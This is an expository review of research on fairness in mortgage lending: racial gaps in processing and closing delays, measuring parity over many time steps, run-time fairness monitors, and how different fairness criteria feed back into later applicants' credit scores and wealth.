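Vickery discussed a draft of the paper at a conference and questioned what the processing times measured. They ran from application to the lender's final action, which for a completed loan is the closing. When someone is buying a home, the lender's speed often doesn't determine the closing date. A late home inspection, a legal problem with the property, or the buyer and seller's preferred date can delay it. Some borrowers also choose to close at the end of the month to reduce the interest they pay in advance.

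Refinancing involves no sale, so it should give a cleaner measure of the lender's own speed. The gap for refinance loans was only zero to one day, and Vickery asked whether this was a "red flag" that factors outside the lender's control explained the results. He also asked whether the gaps reflected discrimination or differences between borrowers that the data did not capture. Such differences are a serious possibility because HMDA records from those years had no credit scores. If lenders spend longer on riskier files, as Adelino and colleagues found, some of the gap could come from differences in credit.

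Rajan reads the gap within lenders as evidence that the same lender treated Black and White borrowers differently. That conclusion seems too strong given the result for refinancing. Vickery nonetheless considered the speed and ease of getting a loan an important part of its quality. He also suggested that lending through the FHA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which the draft left out, deserved much more attention. Slow, bureaucratic processing in those programs may have helped push borrowers towards private-label loans.

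The reason for the extra days matters for default-rate parity. Cutting them could raise defaults if lenders were using them to check Black applicants' files more thoroughly, but a lender could cut them without harming anyone if they came from poor service or lost paperwork. Wei and Zhao's averages don't distinguish between these causes. Adelino and colleagues found evidence that checking lowers defaults, but it comes from private-label loans, where the racial gap in processing times was smallest.

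### Late closings and approval rates

Some Black applicants may wait longer because their applications need more work before the lender can approve them. *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) found that about half of US mortgages close in the last week of the month, although applications arrive steadily all month. At the start of the month, the approval rate for Black applicants was 2.4 percentage points lower than known differences could explain. By the end of the month, the gap was about zero.

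Giacoletti and colleagues attribute much of the change to loan officers' targets. Black applicants were more likely to need paperwork refiled, valuations revised or credit errors fixed, and officers had more reason to help when they needed to complete loans before the month ended. The gap narrowed by 25% to 35% more among officers who had recently made fewer loans than their colleagues. Loans to Black applicants made in the last week of the month were relatively less likely to default, which suggests that officers had not simply lowered their standards.

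HMDA records the date of closing but not the date on which a lender decided to approve a loan, so some of the pattern could reflect borrowers' choice of closing date. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' choices and finances explain less than half of the pattern. If they are right, a deadline for processing files would have to come with extra help for applicants. Otherwise, staff could meet the deadline by denying the applications that need the most work, which would move the bank closer to waiting-time parity but further from admission parity.

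### Delays that harm borrowers

Delay can also affect what happens after a borrower gets the loan. The Philadelphia Fed's *Do Mortgage Borrowing Experiences Differ by Race and Ethnicity* (2025) used a national survey of people who took out mortgages between 2013 and 2021. About 21% reported a delayed closing. Black borrowers were 8 percentage points more likely to report one than White borrowers with similar finances and loans. Among people buying homes with conventional loans, which mostly have no government insurance or guarantee, the gap was 20 percentage points.

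The survey could not compare borrowers at the same lender, so it could not rule out that Black borrowers used lenders with worse service. It also relied on people's memories. But linked loan records showed a lasting association between delays and borrowers' behaviour. When interest rates fell in 2020 and 2021, borrowers with more to gain from refinancing were more likely to pay off their old loans. This response was about half as strong among those who had experienced delays.

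Yoon (2025), in *Barriers to Reentry*, tested whether delays cause people to miss chances to refinance. The study followed home-purchase loans made in 18 states between 2014 and 2021 and counted a closing as delayed if it came more than 60 days after the sale contract. Borrowers who find paperwork difficult may both close late and avoid refinancing, so Yoon used changes in loan officers' workloads to isolate the effect of delay. An applicant is more likely to face a delay when her officer has many open files, and she can't easily see or influence that workload when she applies.

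Using this method, Yoon estimated that a delay reduced the chance of refinancing in a given quarter by 16% to 24%, compared with 3.5% to 4.9% in the simple comparison. Yoon attributes part of the difference to delays that buyers and sellers cause themselves, which are unlikely to discourage refinancing. But an overworked officer may also make mistakes or answer fewer calls, so the larger estimate could include other effects of bad service. Delays mostly reduced refinancing with the same lender and had a negligible effect on refinancing with a new one.

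After accounting for differences in borrowers, loans and lenders, Yoon found that minority borrowers were 1.84 percentage points more likely to have a delayed closing. The overall rate of delay was 9.9%. The gap is much smaller than the one in the survey, partly because the survey counted any postponement and Yoon counted only long delays. Yoon found a larger gap in places with more racial hostility and less competition between lenders, and considers this consistent with bias among lenders.

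Yoon estimated the lifetime cost of missed refinancing at $6,548 per delayed borrower using a simple calculation and $8,515 using a simulation, both in present value. Higher payments also leave a household with less money to absorb a job loss or illness, so delays could contribute to defaults, though Yoon's estimates do not establish that link. If it exists, shortening waits for a group that faces more delays would also help reduce its default rate.

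In the simulation, automatic refinancing removed the difference in payments between delayed and other borrowers. It also reduced total payments, although lenders charged somewhat higher rates because they expected borrowers to repay their loans early.

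## Measuring parity over many time steps

A bank can satisfy admission parity in every month of a year and violate it over the year as a whole, or the reverse. The result depends on whether an analyst divides before or after adding up the months. For a given group, let Sₜ be the number of people the bank approves at step t and Dₜ the number who apply. Over T steps,

step-wise rate at step t = Sₜ / Dₜ

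aggregate rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T) / (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)

The same formulas apply to average waits and default rates. Two invented banks show how far apart the step-wise and aggregate results can be.

| | Bank 1, Group A | Bank 1, Group B | Bank 2, Group A | Bank 2, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 80 / 100 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% | 80 / 100 = 80% | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Month 2 | 4 / 20 = 20% | 20 / 100 = 20% | 20 / 100 = 20% | 80 / 100 = 80% |
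| Both months | 84 / 120 = 70% | 36 / 120 = 30% | 100 / 200 = 50% | 100 / 200 = 50% |

Bank 1 has no gap in either month but an aggregate gap of 40 percentage points. Bank 2 has a gap of 60 points in each month but no aggregate gap.

A group's aggregate rate is the average of its rates at each step, weighted by how many of its members applied at that step. At Bank 1, five-sixths of Group A's applications came in the generous month, compared with one-sixth of Group B's. This pattern is known as Simpson's paradox, and it also appeared in Wei and Zhao's mortgage processing times. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing only applicants who share any trait that is a legitimate reason for different results, such as the university department they apply to.

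Whether the month of application is a legitimate reason depends on why Bank 1 became stricter. If it ran short of money in month two, both groups faced the same shortage. If it became stricter because it expected more applications from Group B, the monthly figures would not show the discrimination.

### Adding up before dividing

Several earlier measures of long-term fairness add up the gaps between groups at each step. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, argue against this with an example. At the first step, a bank rejects its only blue applicant and all 100 red applicants. At the second, it approves all 100 blue applicants and the only red applicant. The approval rates match at both steps, so the gaps add up to zero, even though the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red applicants.

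Xu and colleagues call the problem "temporal discrimination", because people in the same group count for more or less depending on when they apply. Each red applicant at the first step counts a hundredth as much as the one at the second. If the bank had given its single red approval to someone at the first step instead, the sum of squared gaps would have risen from 0 to about 1, while the aggregate gap would have stayed at 98 points. A bank judged by the sum of squared gaps therefore does best to approve red applicants when few of them apply. Xu and colleagues recommend totalling approvals and applicants over all steps before computing each group's approval rate, and they designed a learning algorithm that reduces the aggregate gap.

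Step-wise gaps are also noisy. Suppose each applicant to a bank has a 50% chance of approval, regardless of group, and 25 people from each group apply every month. The monthly approval rates will differ by about 11 points on average by chance, and taking absolute values prevents these gaps from cancelling out. Over four years, the aggregate rates would typically differ by less than 2 points. Lazri and colleagues prefer aggregate rates partly for this reason, but MAFE-Loan reports the underlying counts at every step, so an analyst can compute both.

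Aggregate rates ignore timing. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that moving an approval from one step to another leaves the measure unchanged, but this also lets an institution hide long periods of unequal treatment. Bank 2 could reject most Group B applicants for a year, then restore parity by favouring the group the next year. Approving other people in the second year does not help those rejected in the first. Shortly before an audit, a bank could also calculate how many more Group B applicants it needs to approve, and approve them with little regard to who can repay.

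Xu and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of rates, that they do not show the size of the denominator. In one of their simulations, the rate is vaccinations divided by new infections, so two groups could have the same rate even if one had ten times as many infections.

### Discounting and more than two groups

Xu and colleagues and Lazri and colleagues both allow later steps to count for less. They multiply the counts at each step by a power of a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1:

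discounted rate = (S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + …) / (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

With a discount factor of 0.9, Bank 2's approval rates become 51.6% for Group A and 48.4% for Group B. The 3-point gap arises because Group B's approvals came later. Discounting therefore reveals some delays, but it reduces two monthly gaps of 60 points to a small one. It also gives the oldest decisions the most weight. At 0.9 a month, a default three years into a run has about 2% of the weight of one at the start. This weighting suits a planner choosing a policy for the future, but an auditor looking back would probably care most about recent decisions.

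With more than two groups, there is no single difference to report. Xu and colleagues use the range, which is the highest rate minus the lowest. Lazri and colleagues use the standard deviation of the groups' rates, for example to compare four regions in their health care simulation. Suppose nine groups have an approval rate of 60% and a tenth has a rate of 40%. The range is 20 points, but the standard deviation is only 6. The more groups there are, the less one badly treated group affects the standard deviation. The range doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't reflect the groups between the extremes. For two groups, the standard deviation is half the absolute difference, so a regulator can't apply the same tolerance to both measures.

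### Monitoring decisions as they happen

A run-time monitor is a program that reads a system's decisions one by one as it runs and updates its estimate of the gap after each decision. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, designed monitors that also report a confidence interval. These monitors can issue warnings but do not change decisions.

In the simplest case, the monitor pairs the first applicant from Group A with the first from Group B, the second with the second, and so on. A pair scores 1 if the bank approved only the applicant from A, −1 if it approved only the one from B, and 0 if it treated them alike. The average score is the estimated gap in approval rates. After n pairs, the margin of error is

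margin = √((2/n) × ln(2/δ))

where δ is the chance of error that the user accepts. At 95% confidence, the margin is 27 points after 100 pairs, 8.6 points after 1,000 and 2.7 points after 10,000. Default gaps may be only a few points wide, and a margin of 2 points would take about 18,400 ended loans from each group.

This "pointwise" guarantee applies to a single check of the estimate. If an auditor checks after every decision, the chance that at least one interval has missed the true value keeps growing. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a miss is eventually certain, even for a fair coin. They also provide "uniform" intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value at all steps at once. These are wider; by their formula, the margin after 1,000 pairs is about 19 points instead of 8.6. A regulator who plans to act on the first alarm needs uniform intervals.

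Guarantees become much weaker when the monitor can't observe everything that affects decisions. Henzinger and colleagues tested a more general monitor on a simulated bank with 171 hidden states, which covered details such as whether a borrower repays. Updating the estimated approval gap took 47 millionths of a second on average. But the error formula requires an upper limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run pattern, and the safe limit was about 170,000 steps. After about 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly converged, yet the 95% interval still covered every possible gap from −100 to 100 points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about a trillion observations, compared with about 740 pairs for the simple monitor. At the 2018 rate of 10.3 million mortgage applications in the HMDA data, the whole US market would take tens of thousands of years to produce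 a trillion observations.

Henzinger and colleagues also explain why a monitor should assess the actual sequence of decisions instead of an average over possible sequences. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, then tosses only that coin. Heads and tails are equally likely on average over both choices, but every actual sequence is heavily biased. Similarly, a bank that chose at random which group to favour and then kept favouring it would be fair only on average over the possible choices. Xu and colleagues average the counts over possible runs before comparing groups, so their measure would give this bank a gap of zero. Lazri and colleagues compute the gap within each run before averaging, so their measure would give it a nonzero gap.

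Baumeister and colleagues take a different approach. Their monitor reports a single estimate without an interval, and it limits early false alarms by adding imaginary cases to each group:

estimate = (approvals + p × k) / (applications + k)

k is the number of imaginary cases, and p is the share of them that count as approved. In a simulated hiring test, k was 24, p was 50%, and the monitor raised an alarm when the gap exceeded 10 points. The alarm stayed on from about time point 85 when the company accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, but there was no alarm when it accepted 50% of both.

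The fair company was easy to assess because the imaginary cases had the same acceptance rate as the real ones. Suppose instead that a bank approves 80% of each group, but 1,000 people from Group A have applied and only 25 from Group B. With the same settings, the estimates are 79% for Group A and 65% for Group B, and the monitor raises a false alarm. This happens because the imaginary cases make up almost half of Group B's total but only a small share of Group A's.

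### Parity that ends with the audit

A system that is fair up to step T can be biased afterwards. The longer it was fair, the longer the change takes to show up in aggregate rates. Suppose 100 people from each group apply every month, and a bank approves 60% of both groups for a year. From month 13, it approves 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B. The gap between the groups' aggregate approval rates is 2.3 percentage points after one month of unequal treatment and reaches 10 points only after six. If the bank had treated the groups equally for five years first, the gap would take 30 months to reach 10 points.

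An auditor can use a rolling window instead. The measured gap reaches 10 points after four months with a 12-month window and after one month with a three-month window, though shorter windows are noisier. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the bank's rule and its applicants stay the same, so their intervals are not guaranteed to hold after the bank changes its rule.

Some systems enforce parity as well as measure it. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) introduces "fairness shields", which override decisions when necessary to keep a group gap within a limit over a fixed or repeating period, at the lowest possible cost. The thesis gives a counterexample in which one type, the "static-fair" shield, is not periodically fair. Similarly, Bank 1 had parity in each of two months but not over the two months combined. A rule that requires parity every quarter therefore does not guarantee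 it over the year.

### Approvals, waits and defaults from different years

A bank knows its approval rate on the day it decides, but waits take weeks to observe and defaults can take years. A dashboard that shows all three for the same month therefore describes different cohorts, meaning groups of people who applied at different times. For a bank that makes three-year loans, the figures for March 2026 might cover:

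| Rate | People included | When they applied |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | Applicants in March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Average wait | Borrowers who received money in March 2026 | Mostly early 2026 |
| Default rate | Borrowers whose loans ended in March 2026 | From early 2023 onwards |

MAFE-Loan's counts have the same structure, because they cover the applicants, payouts and ended loans at each step. Summing over a long run makes the cohorts overlap more, but the most recent applicants still affect the admission rate long before they can affect the default rate.

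The mismatch can be seriously misleading when a bank changes its rule. If the bank with three risk bands switches from using the same cut-off for both groups to approving equal shares of them, or the reverse, the dashboard may combine approvals under the new policy with defaults on loans made under the old one.

| | Gap in approval rates | Gap in default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off throughout | 20 points | 2.4 points |
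| Equal approvals throughout | 0 | 6.7 points |
| Dashboard after a switch to equal approvals | 0 | 2.4 points |
| Dashboard after a switch to the same cut-off | 20 points | 6.7 points |

After a switch to equal approvals, the bank appears to come close to both admission parity and default-rate parity until the new loans start to default. After the opposite switch, it appears to have both unequal approvals and unequal default rates. A manager who saw the 6.7-point default gap might raise Group B's cut-off further, although the new rule had already removed the cause of the gap.

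A fixed follow-up window, like the one Elzayn and colleagues used for defaults, solves this if the bank reports all three rates for the same applicants. Baumeister and colleagues applied a two-year window to the COMPAS records from Florida. Their monitor compared error rates between groups and could count a defendant as a false alarm only after two years without a new offence, so it produced no results for the first two years. It then detected a gap of more than 10 points between Black and White defendants in less than a month.

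Baumeister and colleagues consider the two-year delay relatively unimportant because institutions use such tools for a long time. That is reasonable if the tool stays the same, but a bank that retrains its scoring model every year would learn each model's final default rates only after replacing it. For such a bank, early signs of trouble, like missed payments in the first six months, may be more useful than final default rates, even though they leave out later defaults.

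## How each criterion changes later applicants

A bank's decisions affect who applies next. Borrowers who repay come back with better credit records, borrowers who default come back with worse ones, and people who keep getting rejected may give up. A rule that satisfies a parity criterion when it is applied can therefore narrow or widen the gap between groups among later applicants.

### The borrower's break-even point

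Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of this feedback. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by g points, defaulting lowers it by l points, and a rejection leaves it unchanged. For someone whose chance of repaying is p,

expected change = p × g − (1 − p) × l = p × (g + l) − l

The expected change is positive only if p is above l / (g + l). An applicant below that break-even point will have a higher score on average if the bank turns her down.

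In Liu and colleagues' experiments, repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, so the break-even probability of repayment was 150/225, or two-thirds. In MAFE-Loan, where both changes are 100 points, it is one half. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying therefore lowers her expected score in Liu and colleagues' model and raises it in MAFE-Loan.

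If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Under this assumption, a bank that cares only about profit never lowers a group's average score. But it rejects applicants whose chance of repayment falls between the two points, here 67% and 80%, and who would gain from a loan on average.

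MAFE-Loan has a timing effect that the one-round model leaves out. Default cuts a loan short, so early in a run defaulters are the first borrowers to return to the applicant pool. The pool can therefore get worse even if most loans are eventually repaid.

### When equal approvals help the weaker group

This example uses the same two groups of 100 applicants, whose chances of repaying range from 0.9 down to 0.5. With a uniform cut-off of 0.75, the lender approved 35 people in Group 2. Admission parity raised that to 60 by adding loans to 25 people with a 0.7 chance of repaying. The table shows how the average credit score of all 100 Group 2 members changes.

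| Points gained by repaying, lost by defaulting | Break-even chance | 35 approved | 60 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 50% | +24.0 | +34.0 |
| 75, 150 | 67% | +13.9 | +15.8 |
| 75, 300 | 80% | +5.6 | −3.8 |

Admission parity helps Group 2 in the first two rows and lowers its average score in the last row, although the bank makes the same loans in every row.

Parity can raise a group's average score by less than a uniform threshold would. With the 75- and 150-point steps, a bank with a cut-off of 0.65 approves 60 people from Group 2 and 80 from Group 1. Raising Group 2's approvals to 80 cuts its average gain from 15.8 points to 12.8, because the 20 extra borrowers are below the break-even point. Liu and colleagues call this "relative harm" and use "active harm" for a fall in the average score.

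Admission parity is provably most likely to do harm when the disadvantaged group is small. A bank under this constraint chooses the common approval rate that earns the most. If the group is a small part of its business, lending too much to that group costs the bank little, while cutting back lending to the majority would cost it a lot. The bank therefore sets the common rate close to the one it would choose for the majority alone.

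Liu and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, with Black people making up 18% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, admission parity lowered Black people's average score, while equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it. At that ratio, a bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends to few people, and admission parity gives both groups the same low approval rate.

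Equal opportunity can lead a bank to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would if it maximized only profit. This can happen when the group is very unequal internally, so that a uniform threshold already approves a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other.

Both criteria look better if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. If people it gives a 60% chance of repaying would actually repay 70% of the time, loans that seem likely to hurt them would help. Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping parity and maximising the group's expected score gain, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example with 75- and 150-point steps, that would mean approving the 60 people in Group 2 whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds, if the bank could afford it.

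### What equal default rates do to later scores

The same calculation works for default-rate parity, which Liu and colleagues did not study. The bank with three risk bands had applicants with repayment chances of 95%, 85% and 70%. If repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a loan raises the expected score whenever the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. All three bands are above that threshold, so each loan raises the borrower's expected score, by 63.75, 41.25 and 7.5 points respectively.

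| Policy | Approved (A, B) | A's average gain | B's average gain | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off | 90, 70 | 50.6 | 35.6 | 15.0 |
| Equal approvals | 90, 90 | 50.6 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Equal default rates | 90, 45 | 50.6 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

The gap in scores widens under every policy. It widens most under default-rate parity, because the bank withholds loans that would have helped Group B. The bank could instead equalise default rates by approving everyone in Group A and about 67 people from Group B, which would widen the gap by about 17 points.

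Default-rate parity has the opposite effect when the borrowers it excludes are below the break-even point. In the five-score example, raising Group 2's cut-off from 0.55 to 0.65 makes the default rates almost equal and increases Group 2's average gain from 12.8 points to 15.8.

These figures describe credit scores, which may not change in line with people's real chances of repaying. A repaid loan can raise the score of an already reliable borrower just by giving lenders new information about her, without changing her group's base rate. MAFE-Loan predicts future payments from the updated record, so it treats the change as real.

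### Groups that leave the pool

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied whether people keep using a system at all. In their model,

group size next step = group size now × share who stay + new arrivals

If a constant share of members stays at each step, the group's size settles at new arrivals per step / (1 − share who stay). With 100 arrivals per step, a group that keeps 90% of its members settles at 1,000 people, and one that keeps 80% settles at 500.

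The share of a group's members who stay depends on how well the system treats them, which depends on the group's size. A lender that minimises its total errors gives more weight to the larger group, so its rule fits that group better and a larger share of its members stay. For systems that people leave because of inaccurate decisions, Zhang and colleagues proved that once the groups' relative sizes start to shift, they keep shifting in the same direction. The result holds for a uniform threshold, admission parity and a version of equal opportunity.

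Under the paper's formula, a group with steady arrivals can't shrink below the number of newcomers, so the paper's warning that a group may disappear from the pool entirely doesn't hold for such a group. Its share of the pool can still approach zero if hardly anyone leaves the other group.

A criterion prevents this if it equalises whatever makes people leave. For loans, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people stay if the lender approves them. If so, admission parity would keep the same share of each group, and the groups' relative sizes would depend only on arrivals.

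Other researchers extended the lending model to many rounds. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) simulated two groups of borrowers with a fixed pool of applicants. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das et al., 2026) reports that in this simulation equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while profit-seeking did not, and that one-round analysis failed to predict the system's behavior. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu et al., 2020) studied how the share of qualified people in each group changes over time. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) lists that study among several that found conditions under which no threshold rule leads to equality.

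Zhang and Hosoi proved a related result for mortgages. Suppose that, for every level at or above the cut-off, the better-off group has more people above that level, and that everyone's chance of repaying is strictly between 0 and 1. If both groups face the same cut-off, the better-off group gains at least as much on average as the other group, so the gap between them can't shrink. Zhang and Hosoi propose changing the penalty for a late payment instead of the cut-off. If the penalty is twice the gain from a timely payment, the break-even chance of repaying is two-thirds. If the penalty equals the gain, it is one half.

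The results are sensitive to how scores change. Zhang and Hosoi note that Williams and Kolter used a slightly different update rule from Liu and colleagues and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that profit-seeking could increase inequality and fairness constraints could sometimes make the groups converge.

### When a fairer rule also costs the lender less

The usual trade-off between fairness and profit assumes a fixed population. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when a fairer policy could become better for the lender too, once each policy has changed the population.

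They consider a lender that puts some weight on fairness, from 0 (only its own losses matter) to 1 (only fairness matters). For each weight, they find the best policy for today's population, let its loans change people's scores, and apply the same policy again. A weight is a bad choice if, in this second round, some higher weight does at least as well on both the lender's losses and fairness, and better on one of them.

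How each criterion changes later applicants depends on what happens to applicants at the lender's break-even point. Suppose the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so that an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying is at that point. Suppose also that repaying would raise her chance to 88%, which would make her next loan worth 0.88 − 0.12 × 4 = 0.40 to the lender. If she defaults, the lender turns her away next time and loses nothing more. Approving her today is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 in the next round, while rejecting her is worth nothing. The lender can also profit from approving people slightly below its break-even point.

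Valdrighi and colleagues proved that when this future gain is positive for the disadvantaged group, ignoring fairness or giving it only a small weight is a bad choice. Their proof uses a "Rawlsian" measure of fairness, which depends only on the rejection rate of the worse-off group. Admission parity depends on the gap between the groups, which a lender can also close by rejecting more people from the better-off group, losing future customers there. The result therefore holds for admission parity only if the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group exceeds its loss on the other, and if the disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the other.

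The difference was large in a simulation of 500,000 applicants based on the same 2003 credit scores, in which 12% of applicants were Black. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, and it cost the borrower 150 points. With the Rawlsian measure, the lowest fairness weight that was not a bad choice rose with the reward for repaying:

| Points gained by repaying | Lowest reasonable fairness weight | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
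|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for White applicants did not change at these weights. When Valdrighi and colleagues instead measured fairness by the gap in rejection rates, with 75 points for repaying, the lender raised the cut-off for White applicants as the weight on fairness increased. Its losses after the population had changed were lowest when it ignored fairness, so the trade-off between admission parity and profit remained.

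The comparison also leaves out the lender's losses in the first round, when it makes the loans that change people's scores. This hardly matters if the threshold falls slightly, because lending to applicants near the break-even point costs almost nothing. It matters more if the threshold falls by 75 or 100 points.

A lender can gain even as applicants become less qualified. Valdrighi and colleagues considered a lender that wants accurate decisions and counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as an error. They ran a case in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, Black applicants became less qualified, and the lender's decisions became more accurate because more of the people it rejected would have defaulted. A lender that counted only profits and losses on the loans it made saw no such improvement.

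The main experiments also take 50 points off the score of anyone the lender rejects. Liu and colleagues leave rejected applicants' scores unchanged and consider the real effect of a denied credit inquiry small. The penalty does not affect the lender's profits in these runs, since people below the cut-off stay below it. But it makes loans look much better for borrowers, because approval is then better than rejection whenever the chance of repaying is above (150 − 50) / 225, or 44%, instead of 67%.

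### Equal decisions and equal wealth

Palit and colleagues compared parity in decisions with parity in the wealth that loans create. Their simulator, Eutopia, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Starting wealth is based on a standard dataset of adult incomes in which men are richer. A borrower who repays becomes wealthier. Members of a group apply more often when the group is wealthier and when the lender has recently approved more of its members.

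The lender learns its policy by trial and error, taking into account how applicants respond. Its goal is either profit alone or profit plus fairness. Fairness is measured by either the approval rate among people who would repay, as in equal opportunity, or average wealth. For either measure, the lender can try to close the gap between men and women, help the worse-off group, or raise the two groups' total. The table gives averages over ten runs.

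| Fairness goal | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth growth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Approval of repayers: close the gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Approval of repayers: help the worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| Approval of repayers: raise the total | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |
| Wealth: close the gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Wealth: help the worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
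| Wealth: raise the total | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

Closing the gap in approvals had almost no effect on wealth. Early on, the lender brought men's and women's approval rates to within about one percentage point of each other, after which the fairness goal no longer influenced its decisions. But men applied four times as often as women, so they received four times as many loans per person. Women gradually stopped applying, and the share of women the lender reached in each training period fell from a peak of 5–7% to 1.8% by the end. An auditor who looked only at approval rates would have seen near-perfect admission parity throughout.

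A simpler version of the lender, which ignored how applicants respond, ended up approving nearly everyone under most of the fairness goals. This satisfied admission parity, but men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's.

The three equal-opportunity policies also left 15% to 26% of each group without a loan throughout the simulation. When the goal was to close the wealth gap, almost everyone got at least one. Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should aim for equal outcomes and that closing the wealth gap is the best way to achieve them.

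The table supports the recommendation to close the wealth gap, but it doesn't support targeting outcomes rather than decisions in general. The other two wealth goals produced larger gaps than maximizing profit alone, because women's wealth grew seven to ten times as fast as men's. The equal-opportunity policy that helped the worse-off group had the second-smallest average gap, but its results varied widely (standard deviation 1,329).

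Eutopia also favours generous lending by design. A borrower who defaults loses no wealth, so her break-even chance of repaying is zero and a loan can never hurt her. In the model of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, some people who never received a loan might have been worse off with one. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, each person's chance of default also stays the same, so repaying a loan makes borrowers richer but does not make them less likely to default.

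### The long-run price of closing the gap

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, calculated how much profit a lender gives up by keeping two groups' average scores close together. Their criterion limits the gap in scores after lending, so it is neither admission parity nor default-rate parity. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of the best possible profit that the constraint can cost:

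price of fairness = largest value of (1 − best fair profit / best profit)

Over one round, the loss can approach 100% as the permitted gap shrinks to zero. This can happen even when the two groups start with almost identical scores, if the lender refuses loans that would be bad for both itself and the borrower. This is a worst case, and the typical loss may be much lower.

Over many rounds, closing the gap between groups can cost the lender almost nothing. Jabbari and Wang propose an investment policy that lends to everyone whose score would rise on average, including people on whom the lender expects to lose money at first. These people become profitable as their scores rise, so the lender bears the early losses once and earns more from then on. Because scores have a maximum, the better-off group eventually stops improving and the other group catches up.

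This doesn't contradict Zhang and Hosoi, because the scale here has a maximum that their proof assumes nobody reaches. The maximum also means the gap may take a long time to close, and some of it can remain because the lender never funds people below the borrower's break-even point. The low price is guaranteed only if the permitted gap is large enough to allow for these people.

The proofs need strong assumptions. In one version, scores change after every loan, and everyone the policy funds must have a very low risk of default. The highest allowed risk is the better-off group's advantage divided by the length of the score scale and by a large constant. If the advantage is a tenth of the scale and the constant is 10, the limit is 1%. Someone with a 1% risk is unprofitable only if a default costs the lender more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. If the ratio were lower, the policy would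 have no unprofitable borrowers to invest in.

Jabbari and Wang relax this condition in another version, where the lender makes several loans to each person before updating her score. The lender must make at least 5 × (g + l) × log T loans per update, where T is the number of rounds. With a gain of 10 points, a loss of 20 and 100 rounds, that is about 690 loans.

Their simulation is more encouraging. They followed a million simulated applicants for 100 rounds, using repayment chances that broke one of the proof's assumptions. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than the other three policies, including one that maximised immediate profit. Jabbari and Wang conclude that fairness constraints and profit eventually align if the lender can absorb the initial loss. The investment would cost more for a lender that values early profits more than late ones, or that might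 fail before the investment pays off.

### Can feedback remove the conflict between criteria?

The impossibility theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues, which concern conflicts between common fairness criteria, apply when groups have different base rates. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) argues that a population's response to decisions can remove this conflict. "Performative" describes decisions that change the people they concern. Valdrighi and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the effects of decisions can make common criteria compatible.

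This works only if the response makes the groups' base rates equal, since the theorems' only other exception is perfect prediction. Lending does not do this automatically. For the bank with three risk bands, the gap in scores grew under a uniform threshold, admission parity and default-rate parity. If chances of repaying follow scores, the gap in base rates grows too.

The bank could reverse this by favouring Group B. If it approved everyone in B, B's average score would rise by 37.9 points. For A's average to rise by less, the bank could approve at most the 59 safest applicants in A. Approval rates would then be 100% for B and 59% for A, with default rates of 16.5% and 5% respectively. The bank would have to violate both criteria for a while before it could satisfy them together. It would also need to know how borrowers respond, and the improvement would have to last after it stopped favouring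 B.

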